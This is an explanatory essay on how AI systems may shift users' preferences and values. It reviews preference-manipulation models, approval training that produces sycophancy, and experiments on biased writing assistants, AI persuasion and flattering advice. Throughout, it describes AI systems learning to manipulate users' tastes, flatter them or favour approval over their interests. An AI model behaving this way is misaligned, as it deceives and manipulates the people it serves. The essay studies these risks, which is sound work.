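If the assistant is scored on how much she likes each week's reading at the time, shifting her taste scores 27 and serving her original taste scores 10. If it is scored by her original taste throughout, shifting her taste scores −9 and serving her original taste still scores 10. In week ten, with her taste shifted, she would sincerely say that she had never enjoyed her reading more.

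The assistant tries many behaviours during training, which strengthens those that lead to high totals. If it happens to coax her and the total is high, it becomes more likely to coax her again, even if it has no plan to change her.

Carroll and colleagues call a situation *normatively ambiguous* if no way of acting is best under every set of preferences the person could come to have. In their example, a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. He would now want the system never to show him any, but once converted he would always want to see them. The first exposure scores −100 and each later one scores 100, so a system that maximises his total satisfaction over three or more steps will convert him.

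They add that the same numbers can fit a case where the influence seems welcome. Suppose the nurse began with the feuds, and the assistant spent one dull week introducing her to poetry that she came to love. The totals could be the same, but many people would now side with her later taste. The model can show that her two tastes disagree, but someone has to judge which one deserves more weight.

### How far ahead the system plans

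Since the gains from shifting her taste come later, one precaution is to make the assistant plan less far ahead. An assistant that counted only the current week would choose essays, which score 1, over coaxing, which scores 0. But counting even one more week would reverse the choice, because shifting her taste then scores 3 and serving her current taste scores 2.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two possible cognitive states, no randomness and a change that can't be undone. If changing the person gives the system a higher long-run average score than leaving her as she is, changing her is the best policy for any system that plans far enough ahead. In the nurse's case, the long-run average is 3 if the system changes her and 1 if it doesn't.

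Planning less far ahead prevents a system from using influence that takes time to produce results, but it encourages influence whose harms appear later. For example, a misleading headline gets a click today but makes people trust the site less afterward. A system that counts only the next click will choose the headline every time, while one that plans further ahead can learn to avoid it. YouTube explored longer planning partly for this reason.

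### Eight ways to decide whose preferences count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that developers could give a system. The table shows each one applied to the nurse's reading, under three assumptions: doing nothing is worth 0 and doesn't change her taste, nature essays would be worth 0 to her once she loved feuds, and the week of coaxing is worth 0 judged by either taste.

| Objective | How it judges the ten weeks | Choice |
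|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each week by her taste that week | Shift |
| Final reward | Every week by the taste she ends up with | Shift |
| Initial reward | Every week by the taste she starts with | Serve |
| Natural shifts reward | Each week by the taste she would have had without the system | Serve |
| Privileged reward | Every week by one taste that someone has picked as correct | Depends on the pick |
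| Myopic reward | Only the current week, by her taste that week | Serve |
| Constrained real-time reward | By her taste that week, but her tastes must develop as they would have without the system | Serve, if the essays don't alter her taste |
| ParetoUD | The result must be at least as good as doing nothing by every taste she could come to have | Serve |

Someone who sides with the nurse's original taste might conclude that most of these objectives work. Other examples bring out their faults.

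**Real-time and final reward** both let the system score higher by changing the preferences used to judge it. Real-time reward at least counts what the person dislikes as it happens. Final reward doesn't, so it would favour converting Bob even if the system planned only one step ahead. Final reward is attractive because people often judge better in hindsight, but this is less true when the system has shaped their later views.

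**Initial reward, natural shifts reward and privileged reward** each use a standard that the system can't change. Initial reward can trap people in the preferences they had when the system learned them. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist at that point, the system will keep him one, and if he recovers, it will push him back toward those beliefs. In another example, a therapy chatbot learns Charlie's preferences while he approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought, and it keeps encouraging those patterns.

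A fixed standard doesn't even prevent influence. In an example Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek dreams of being a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though by then he would score every period at −10.

Natural shifts reward avoids some of this trapping because it allows for changes that would have happened anyway. But if the nurse would have grown bitter about her father even without the assistant, natural shifts reward gives weight to that bitterness. Privileged reward can avoid that only if someone picks the right preferences for her. Carroll and colleagues classify Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition as a form of privileged reward. Derek's case shows that an assistant can lead a person away from the chosen preferences even while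 serving them.

**Myopic reward, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD** restrict the system more directly. Myopic reward permits the misleading headline and gives up the benefits of planning. Constrained real-time reward rules out all influence, so it might forbid the nature essays if reading them would deepen the nurse's love of nature. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, it allows the system only to do nothing.

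ParetoUD, one of their own proposals, allows influence that every possible version of the person would accept. "UD" stands for "unambiguously desirable", and "Pareto" means that a policy is ruled out if another acceptable one is better by some of the person's tastes and worse by none. The weakness of ParetoUD is that any single version can veto an influence. If the feud-loving nurse would find the essays slightly unpleasant rather than just worthless, the assistant could neither serve her taste nor shift it. Bob's two selves disagree so completely that the system has to leave him alone.

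These examples are tiny, and they assume that the system starts with full information about everyone's preferences and how they would change. They prove that each objective can fail, but they don't measure how often it would fail with real users. Having to learn the preferences would make the problem harder. Carroll and colleagues doubt that a definitive answer exists, but they are cautiously optimistic because people manage to help each other acceptably without one.

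### How training on approval can produce flattery

A chat assistant doesn't have to plan over ten weeks to learn this kind of influence. Developers commonly train one on people's approval as follows:

1. The model writes two replies to the same message.
2. A person reads both and picks the better one.
3. A separate program learns to predict such choices and uses them to score new replies.
4. Training adjusts the model so that its replies score higher.

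The person judges the replies only after reading them, when they may already have changed her mood or beliefs. Carroll and colleagues therefore compare this method to final reward. She can prefer a reply because it flatters her, sounds authoritative or leaves out something awkward, and unless developers take precautions, training will reinforce whatever made her prefer it.

Suppose the nurse asks about her plan to hire a care agency and visit her father every other weekend. One reply praises her thoughtfulness, and another points out that the agency has no weekend staff. If people judging such replies prefer the praise even 55 times in 100, praise will score higher. The harm comes on the first weekend she is away, long after anyone has judged the reply. As with the misleading headline, the training accounts for the immediate benefit but not the later harm.

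Training on satisfaction over several months would capture some of that harm, but it would bring back the problem with the reading list. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for fast food. The assistant learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up eating badly and feeling content, which would have horrified her when she made the request.

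Flattery doesn't always work by changing what people prefer, since many people already enjoy praise. It counts as influence in this model only because the model includes mood and beliefs in a person's cognitive state. The model explains how approval could produce sycophancy, and Carroll and colleagues say that documented cases of sycophancy are consistent with it. This consistency isn't evidence that approval is the main cause, because an AI could also learn flattery by imitating human writing.

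### Advertisements as labels

An AI's description of a person can also change that person, even when the AI isn't rewarded for changing them. Psychologists have long known that labels affect behaviour. In a classic study, people who were called "charitable" after a donation were more likely to give again. Summers, Smith and Reczek (2016) found in *An Audience of One* that an advertisement can act as such a label even if it doesn't describe the person who sees it.

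Ohio State University's *Targeted online ads can actually change how you view yourself* (2016) describes one of the experiments. After 188 students spent ten minutes online, the researchers showed them all the same advertisement for an invented restaurant, Eatery 21, which promised "Refreshingly Sophisticated American Classics". They told some students that they were seeing the advertisement because of their browsing, told others that it was because of details such as their age and gender, and gave the rest no explanation.

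Students who thought the advertisement reflected their browsing were more likely to say it suggested they had sophisticated tastes in food, and more likely to say they would buy a discount voucher for the restaurant. Targeting by age and gender had no such effect on students' stated willingness to buy, presumably because it did not reflect anything the student had done.

In another experiment, an advertisement for an environmentally friendly product made people feel "greener". *Online ads know who you are, but can they change you too?*, an article by the researchers in The Conversation, reports that the advertisement also made them more interested in donating to an environmental charity. This is better evidence of a change in self-image than the voucher is, because the advertisement wasn't for the charity.

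The researchers say the targeting has to be accurate. Advertisements for outdoor products had no effect on people with no interest in the outdoors, although they might make someone who hikes occasionally feel more rugged. But everyone in the restaurant experiment saw the same advertisement regardless of what they had browsed, so the label only had to be plausible. A value profile might likewise influence the nurse only if she found it plausible, and she would probably dismiss one that said she cared only about money.

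These experiments measured how people described themselves and what they said or did soon afterwards. They don't show that a label can change a value someone has held for years.

### Classifications that change people

The philosopher Ian Hacking describes how labels can affect whole groups of people over a much longer time. In *Making Up People*, published in the London Review of Books, he argues that when experts classify people, the people change in response, and the experts then have to revise the classification. He calls this the *looping effect*.

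His main example is multiple personality. Around 1970 a few psychiatrists began to diagnose it, and more and more unhappy people began to show the symptoms. At first a patient had two or three personalities, but within a decade the average was 17. Having many personalities became part of the standard description of the disorder, and therapists tried to draw out more. Television talk shows, conferences and training weekends spread the idea that childhood sexual abuse was the cause, and patients then recovered memories of it.

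Someone could object that the diagnosis was simply false. Hacking replies by separating two claims. People still argue about the first, that there were no multiple personalities in 1955 and many in 1985. He thinks both sides can accept the second, that by 1985 multiple personality had become a way to be a person, to experience oneself, and to deal with family and employers.

Hacking's other example, high-functioning autism, shows that a classification can be accurate and still change people. He thinks it would be absurd to say there were no high-functioning autistic people in 1950. But nobody understood themselves that way then, and by 2000 many people did. Some had begun to argue that others should stop trying to change them.

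The nurse's profile could therefore influence her even if it contained no errors. "Puts family first" could be a fair summary of her past year and still lead her to start seeing the job offer as a test of whether she is that sort of person.

Hacking's evidence is historical, and the loops he describes depended on support from clinics, experts and the media as well as on names. An assistant's private description of one woman has less of that support, but a company that described millions of users with the same few categories would begin to resemble those institutions. Hacking also stresses that people resist, as when gay people took back control of a classification that doctors had imposed on them.

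### Recent tests with AI

Recent experiments come close to testing whether people grow to fit an AI system's description of them, but none settles the question. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports four studies with 1,305 participants, which used predictions rather than descriptions. In the basic task, based on Newcomb's paradox, participants could take both Box A and Box B or only Box B. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if an AI system had predicted that the person would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted both. The contents were already fixed, so taking both boxes always paid a dollar more.

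In one study, 41% of people gave up the certain dollar when they thought an AI system had predicted their choice, compared with 26% when they thought a random wheel had set the contents. In a larger study, the figures were 42% to 45% for AI and 15% for a random process. The supposed AI system made no real predictions, but many people apparently reasoned as though it had correctly predicted their choice.

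In imaginary situations such as a job interview, predictions by human experts also had this effect, and it was somewhat larger than with predictions by AI. Participants rarely explained their choices by saying they preferred one option, so the experiments show a change in how people reasoned rather than in what they valued.

Naito and Shirado also ran five rounds in which the supposed AI always made the same prediction, and its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%. They describe this as a self-fulfilling prophecy. But the improvement came in the group it always predicted would take both boxes. Box B was therefore always empty for them, and they saw the results after each round, so many may have learned to take both boxes to get the dollar. That would make the prediction come true without changing how anyone saw themselves.

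*Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (Shang, Cutrell and colleagues, 2026) tested actual AI-written profiles, though these described how people communicate at work rather than their values. Twenty employees rated themselves on statements such as "I always have a lot to say". They then saw a language model's ratings beside their own, with quotations from their meetings and chats as evidence. Reviewing the profiles led participants to revise some of their own ratings and to find mistakes in the model's.

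The quotations may have reminded people of things they had overlooked, in which case the revisions were improvements. Or people may have deferred to a model that sounded confident, even though it consistently rated people too highly on desirable traits. Every participant reviewed their own profile, so the study can't separate these explanations. Researchers could test them by altering some profiles, as the choice blindness experiments altered people's survey answers, and checking whether people moved towards the false ratings too.

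People don't accept every description AI gives of them. In *Rewriting the Self* (2026), AI rewrote participants' accounts of their own situations in a more positive light. Participants rated the new versions less true to their current selves, by an average of 1.29 points on a five-point scale, and often toned down the most assertive or cheerful phrases. But they also found the new versions closer to the selves they aspired to be. A description that is wrong about someone now could still influence them by giving them something to live up to.

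*AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of research on AI and people's sense of self, mentions a study in which AI copies of participants showed them lives they might have led. Some participants feared that seeing these lives would make them regret their choices or blame themselves more. Many of the harms the review covers are researchers' concerns rather than measured effects. Citing earlier research, *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) goes further and reports that long use of a chatbot can shift people's self-image towards the chatbot's personality without their noticing. This would be more like picking up a friend's habits than believing what the friend says about you.

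### What the remedies assume

One remedy for the reading list is to penalise the assistant for changing the nurse's taste. Micah Carroll and others proposed a method of this kind for recommender systems in 2022. It requires an estimate of how a person's preferences would have developed without the system's influence. Suppose the assistant loses 2 points for every week in which her taste differs from that estimate. Shifting her taste would then score 27 − 18 = 9, just below the 10 points for serving the taste she already has. But if her enjoyment of the feuds were worth 4 points a week, shifting her taste would score 36 − 18 = 18, and the penalty would be too small.

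The penalty is based on the assumption that she should change only as she would have without the assistant, so it would apply in the same way whether the assistant drew her into celebrity feuds or helped her become more patient with her father.

Carroll and colleagues suggest an improvement that could distinguish these cases. In their model, a person's reward function evaluates what the system does but can't directly evaluate a change from one set of preferences to another. If it could, the nurse could give a high score to becoming more patient and a low one to becoming a follower of feuds. These scores would be much like Frankfurt's second-order desires. This approach assumes that what she now wants to want should govern what she becomes, and it could prevent a change that she would be right to make but can't yet see the point of. Still, it seems better than penalizing all change, because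 it takes her view of the change into account.

Flattery may be easier to reduce, because some of the harm it does can be checked against facts. Developers could ask people to judge advice after they have seen how it turned out, or have someone check the agency's weekend cover before judging the reply. Waiting for the outcome relies on the later judgement being better informed and not merely more influenced. That assumption is reasonable when people judge a care agency, but less so when the nurse says whether she is glad she moved.

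Telling people how a profile of them was made could make it more influential, even though openness is the usual remedy for hidden influence. The advertisements changed people's self-image only when people believed they had been targeted because of their own behaviour. The Conversation suggests that the small blue icon disclosing this targeting may be a large part of the cause of this effect, although Ohio State University notes that few people knew what the icon meant. The nurse has to know that her profile comes from a year of her own messages to dispute it, but knowing this also gives her a reason to believe it.

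As a precaution, Shang and colleagues had participants rate themselves before seeing the model's ratings, and didn't show them the names of the traits, which might have influenced their answers. The assistant could likewise ask the nurse to write down what matters to her before it showed her the profile. Her account might be wrong, but she could return to it later and see what had changed.

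## Evidence that AI shifts users' values

If the nurse wrote down what matters to her in June and again in September, after a summer of talking to the assistant, the two accounts might differ. The assistant may have changed a belief, such as whether her father could cope with a paid carer, or an opinion on a particular question, such as whether hospitals should give staff paid leave to look after relatives. It may have changed an intention, such as her plan to phone her sister. Or it may have changed a value, so that independence, for example, now counts for more in all her decisions.

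An opinion usually depends on both values and beliefs, so it can change while the values behind it stay the same. Someone who wants old people to be able to live at home might support a new tax to pay for home care, then turn against it after a chatbot tells her that administrators would get most of the money. She may still care just as much about old people living at home. If the chatbot had made her care less, her answers to related questions, such as whether councils should pay for stairlifts, should have changed too. Experiments on AI influence have mostly measured opinions on the same question the AI discussed, so they can't show whether people's values changed or only their beliefs.

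### Opinions that change while people write

An AI system can change people's opinions without openly arguing with them. In March 2026, the journal Science Advances published two experiments led by Sterling Williams-Ceci, with 2,582 participants. People wrote about social issues while an AI assistant, which the researchers had set to favour one side, suggested ways to continue their sentences. According to the abstract in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*, a survey afterwards found that people's attitudes had moved towards the assistant's position. Most participants did not realise that the suggestions were biased or had influenced them.

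UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known* reports that the assistant leaned left on the death penalty and genetically modified organisms, and right on fracking and voting rights for convicts. People's views moved towards the assistant's position whether it leaned left or right. *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, puts the shift at roughly half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, even when people did not accept the suggested text.

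Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, the senior researcher, told Scientific American. So the nurse could know her assistant was biased and still move towards its view.

The suggestions also had more influence than similar text that simply appeared on the page, so reading the arguments can't explain the whole effect. *Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible explanation. It found that people who write with AI put less effort into recalling ideas and more into judging and developing the ideas in front of them. If people form opinions from whatever considerations come to mind, an assistant that supplies those considerations will influence the opinions they form.

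These findings extend an earlier experiment in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023). In that experiment, 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society, some with an assistant that argued for one side. The assistant affected both what people wrote and the views they gave in a later survey.

In all these experiments, the researchers deliberately biased the assistant, but ordinary assistants may also be biased unintentionally. A 2024 report by the Centre for Policy Studies in London, cited by UNN, found a left-leaning bias in 23 of 24 AI systems' answers to questions about public policy. Such a bias might also shift people's opinions, though these experiments didn't test that. A slight shift may matter little for one writer, but Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* points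 out that if many people used the same biased model, it could sway a whole population's view of a policy.

### How far a chatbot can persuade people

AI systems have larger effects when they are used to persuade. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a typed conversation. Some discussed the policy, typically for 14 minutes, with either an AI model instructed to persuade them by giving information or a human persuader. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

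The AI models moved people about 13 points further than the control chat did. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people about 8 points, even though they had helped choose the issues and spent about eight hours on paid research. After being coached against the AI that had beaten them, the debaters were still less persuasive than the AI. But when the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' typing speed and message length, it did no better than the coached debaters.

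The AI seems to have been more persuasive largely because it said more. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed, compared with about 12 when slowed down. Slowing it down mainly made people find its arguments weaker and feel they had learned less. It had less effect on whether they felt understood. This suggests that the AI changed opinions mostly by changing what people believed about the policies. They didn't necessarily become better informed, because they were largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

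Most of the effect faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

The same study tested whether persuasion affected how much people donated. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI gave 21 pence more on average than the control group, and those who had talked to professional canvassers gave about 7 pence more. About four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. If the AI had made people care more about children in need, some of the effect should probably have remained, though a decision about £1 is a weak test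 of values.

The nurse's assistant may not be trying to persuade her of anything, but over a year it has far more opportunities to influence her than a debate opponent has in 14 minutes. These experiments don't show whether small effects would add up over many conversations or each fade before the next.

### Advice that takes your side

Flattery can change how people judge their own behaviour. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, even one exchange with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a relationship.

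In their preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe two experiments in more detail. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a conflict in which Reddit users had judged that person to be in the wrong. They then read an AI reply that either took their side or agreed with the Reddit users. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that was either sycophantic or not. Both experiments used seven-point scales:

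| | Imagined conflict | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| How far people thought they were in the right | 2.04 points higher with the sycophantic model | 1.04 points higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 1.45 points lower | 0.49 points lower |

People also rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. This gives companies that train models on users' approval a reason to keep the sycophancy.

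Each experiment compared a flattering AI model with a critical one, so the results don't show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. But they do show that it matters whether the model is flattering or critical. If the nurse had quarrelled with her sister about who should look after their father, a critical assistant might leave her ready to apologise, while a flattering one might convince her she had nothing to apologise for.

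Her values could be the same in both cases. The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, so someone who cared about fairness might apply that value while considering only their own side. Repeated flattery could eventually affect values too, if people adjust their principles to fit their judgements about cases. An assistant that excused the nurse in every family quarrel could lead her to judgements that support a principle she would once have rejected. But participants had only one exchange or conversation with the model, so the experiments don't show whether this happens.

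### Looking for changed values in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for effects on values in real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chat assistant. They distinguish values from preferences about particular cases. They define a person as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements don't reflect her own values, or her actions don't fit her values.

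Transcripts rarely show what a person's own values are, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for distortion. For value judgements, this means that a user is handing moral questions to the AI, which gives the AI's values a chance to replace hers. *Actual* distortion occurs only if she ends up making judgements that conflict with her own values. The analysis had four steps:

1. The researchers drew a random sample of about 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025.
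2. One Claude model screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and left about 110,000.
3. A more capable model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the potential for distorted beliefs, value judgements and actions in each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe.
4. Where the potential was moderate or severe, the model looked for signs of actual distortion, such as regret.

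Occasionally asking for Claude's opinion on a moral question would count as a mild case, regularly asking it to settle what is right or wrong as moderate, and telling it "I only trust your ethical guidance" as severe. In many of the flagged conversations, users asked Claude to judge their partner, Claude called the partner "toxic" or "manipulative", and the users accepted this without much argument.

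According to the paper, between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 conversations had severe potential for distorted value judgements. Anthropic's post about the research gives a figure of roughly 1 in 2,100, or about 700 conversations in the sample. Moderate cases were about ten times as common.

These figures depend heavily on the accuracy of the model that rated the conversations. The researchers compared its ratings with human ratings of 50 conversations on seven scales. The model gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time, though coming within one level is easy on a four-level scale. If the model wrongly rated one in 150 of the screened conversations as severe, those errors alone would produce about 700 severe cases. Fifty conversations are too few to rule out an error rate that low. The screening also missed some real cases, so the true rate could be higher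 or lower.

#### Where the potential is highest

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three kinds of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Some difference is expected, because people rarely ask for moral judgments about software. The average across all conversations therefore understates the potential for distortion in conversations like the nurse's.

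The researchers also rated signs that users were vulnerable, dependent on the AI, emotionally attached to it or treating it as an authority. As these signs became more severe, the potential for distortion generally rose. About one conversation in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user. The nurse would probably not count as severely vulnerable on her bad nights, but that is when she is most likely to accept the assistant's account of what she cares about.

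#### No confirmed case of changed values

In 0.048% of conversations, Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had adopted false beliefs, and in 0.018%, signs that they had acted against their own values. For example, some users sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then wrote that "it wasn't me". The researchers found no actual distortion of value judgements in the main sample.

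This is weak evidence that such distortion doesn't happen, because the method could detect it only if the user showed signs of it in the same conversation. Someone who regrets a judgement still has enough of her old values to object to it, so if the assistant had fully changed the nurse's values, she would have felt no regret.

#### Higher ratings and an unexplained rise

The researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion had a higher share of positive ratings than average. Conversations with signs that users had acted against their values had lower ratings. Those in which users had adopted false beliefs were still rated above average, perhaps because these users didn't know the beliefs were false.

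In the same set of rated conversations, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. The rate also rose within the highest-risk subjects, so a shift towards more personal subjects doesn't fully explain the increase. The timing roughly matches the release of two new Claude models, but the increase was spread over several months. Users may have become more willing to discuss their problems, or different users may have started leaving ratings. People may also have submitted fewer complaints about basic mistakes as models made fewer of them, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the ratings. The researchers could not separate these explanations.

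Anthropic studied its own product and used its own models to rate the conversations. Two of the paper's four authors worked at the company and two at outside institutions. Anthropic had an interest in finding low rates, and outsiders can't check the ratings because the conversations are private. But the researchers reported a rise that reflects badly on the product, and they published their rating instructions for others to use on other assistants. The results may not apply to those assistants, which can behave differently and attract different users.

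### What changed, and whether it lasted

The evidence is much stronger for opinions than for values:

| What changed | Strongest evidence | Whether it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Users adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of Claude conversations | Unknown, because researchers saw each conversation separately |
| Opinions | AI persuaders moved views on policies by about 13 points out of 100 | About 2 points remained after five to ten months |
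| Intentions | A sycophantic model left people about half a point out of seven less willing to repair a real conflict | Unknown, because people answered straight after the conversation |
| Actions | AI persuaders raised donations by 21 pence out of £1 | No detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later |
| Values | No confirmed case | Unknown |

Only Sharma and colleagues tried to measure effects on values themselves, and they mainly measured how far people handed their value judgements over to AI. They treat the 2023 writing experiment as evidence of distorted actions, because it changed the views people expressed in their writing. The later survey suggests that people's opinions changed too, but not necessarily their values.

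None of this rules out the possibility that AI shifts people's values. Some opinions, such as those on the death penalty, may depend more on values than opinions about taxes do, so a shift in them could include a small shift in values. Researchers could test this by having people use assistants that favour different values, and measuring the users' own values beforehand and several months afterwards. They could also ask about subjects the assistant had never discussed. If an assistant that favoured independence talked to people only about careers, but their answers about pensions and schools also changed, that would be good evidence of a change in values.

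### Influence that people ask for

Handing a decision to an AI isn't necessarily harmful. Sharma and colleagues distinguish deference from disempowerment, and compare the potential for distortion to a doctor's power over a patient. The doctor controls the medicines and knows more, but this power harms the patient only if the doctor acts against what the patient sees as their own interests. Anthropic likewise stresses that users were not passively manipulated, because they usually asked for the verdicts and scripts they received.

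An invented conversation in the paper shows how hard it is to separate deference from harm. A father going through a divorce asks what to do that night about his eight-year-old daughter, who is crying in her room after a fight about homework. Both AI replies tell him to go and sit with her and not to punish her for screaming at him. One also tells him to forget the homework for the evening, while the other reminds him that he knows his daughter best and asks what feels truer to him. The researchers' grading model classed the more direct reply as supporting disempowerment, but many parents would reasonably prefer it. The researchers acknowledge that their grader sometimes classed replies with identical advice differently only because one added a phrase such as "but you know best".

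The researchers acknowledge that the higher approval ratings could therefore mean that people sometimes want to defer. Being persuaded can also benefit people. If the nurse's AI assistant gave her accurate information about how patients like her father cope with carers, and she changed her mind about leaving, she would have learned something. Similarly, Hackenburg and colleagues say that persuasive AI could leave people better informed about politics, depending on how accurate it is and what it replaces, but accuracy varied widely between the models they tested.

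People's approval of an AI's influence is still poor evidence that it did them any good. Participants in the sycophancy experiments preferred the model that made them less willing to repair their relationships. Sharma and colleagues also mention two randomised trials of sustained AI use, neither of which found discernible long-term benefits for wellbeing. A person's wish to defer to an AI deserves more weight if she knows what she is handing over and has some reason to trust the answer.

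By that standard, the nurse could reasonably ask the assistant to choose for her if she was exhausted and the hospital wanted an answer by Friday, because she would know that she had deferred and could change her mind in the morning. She would have much less control if she asked it only to help write her reply and its suggestions all favoured accepting. She might finish the letter wanting the job more than when she started, without having asked for the assistant's opinion.
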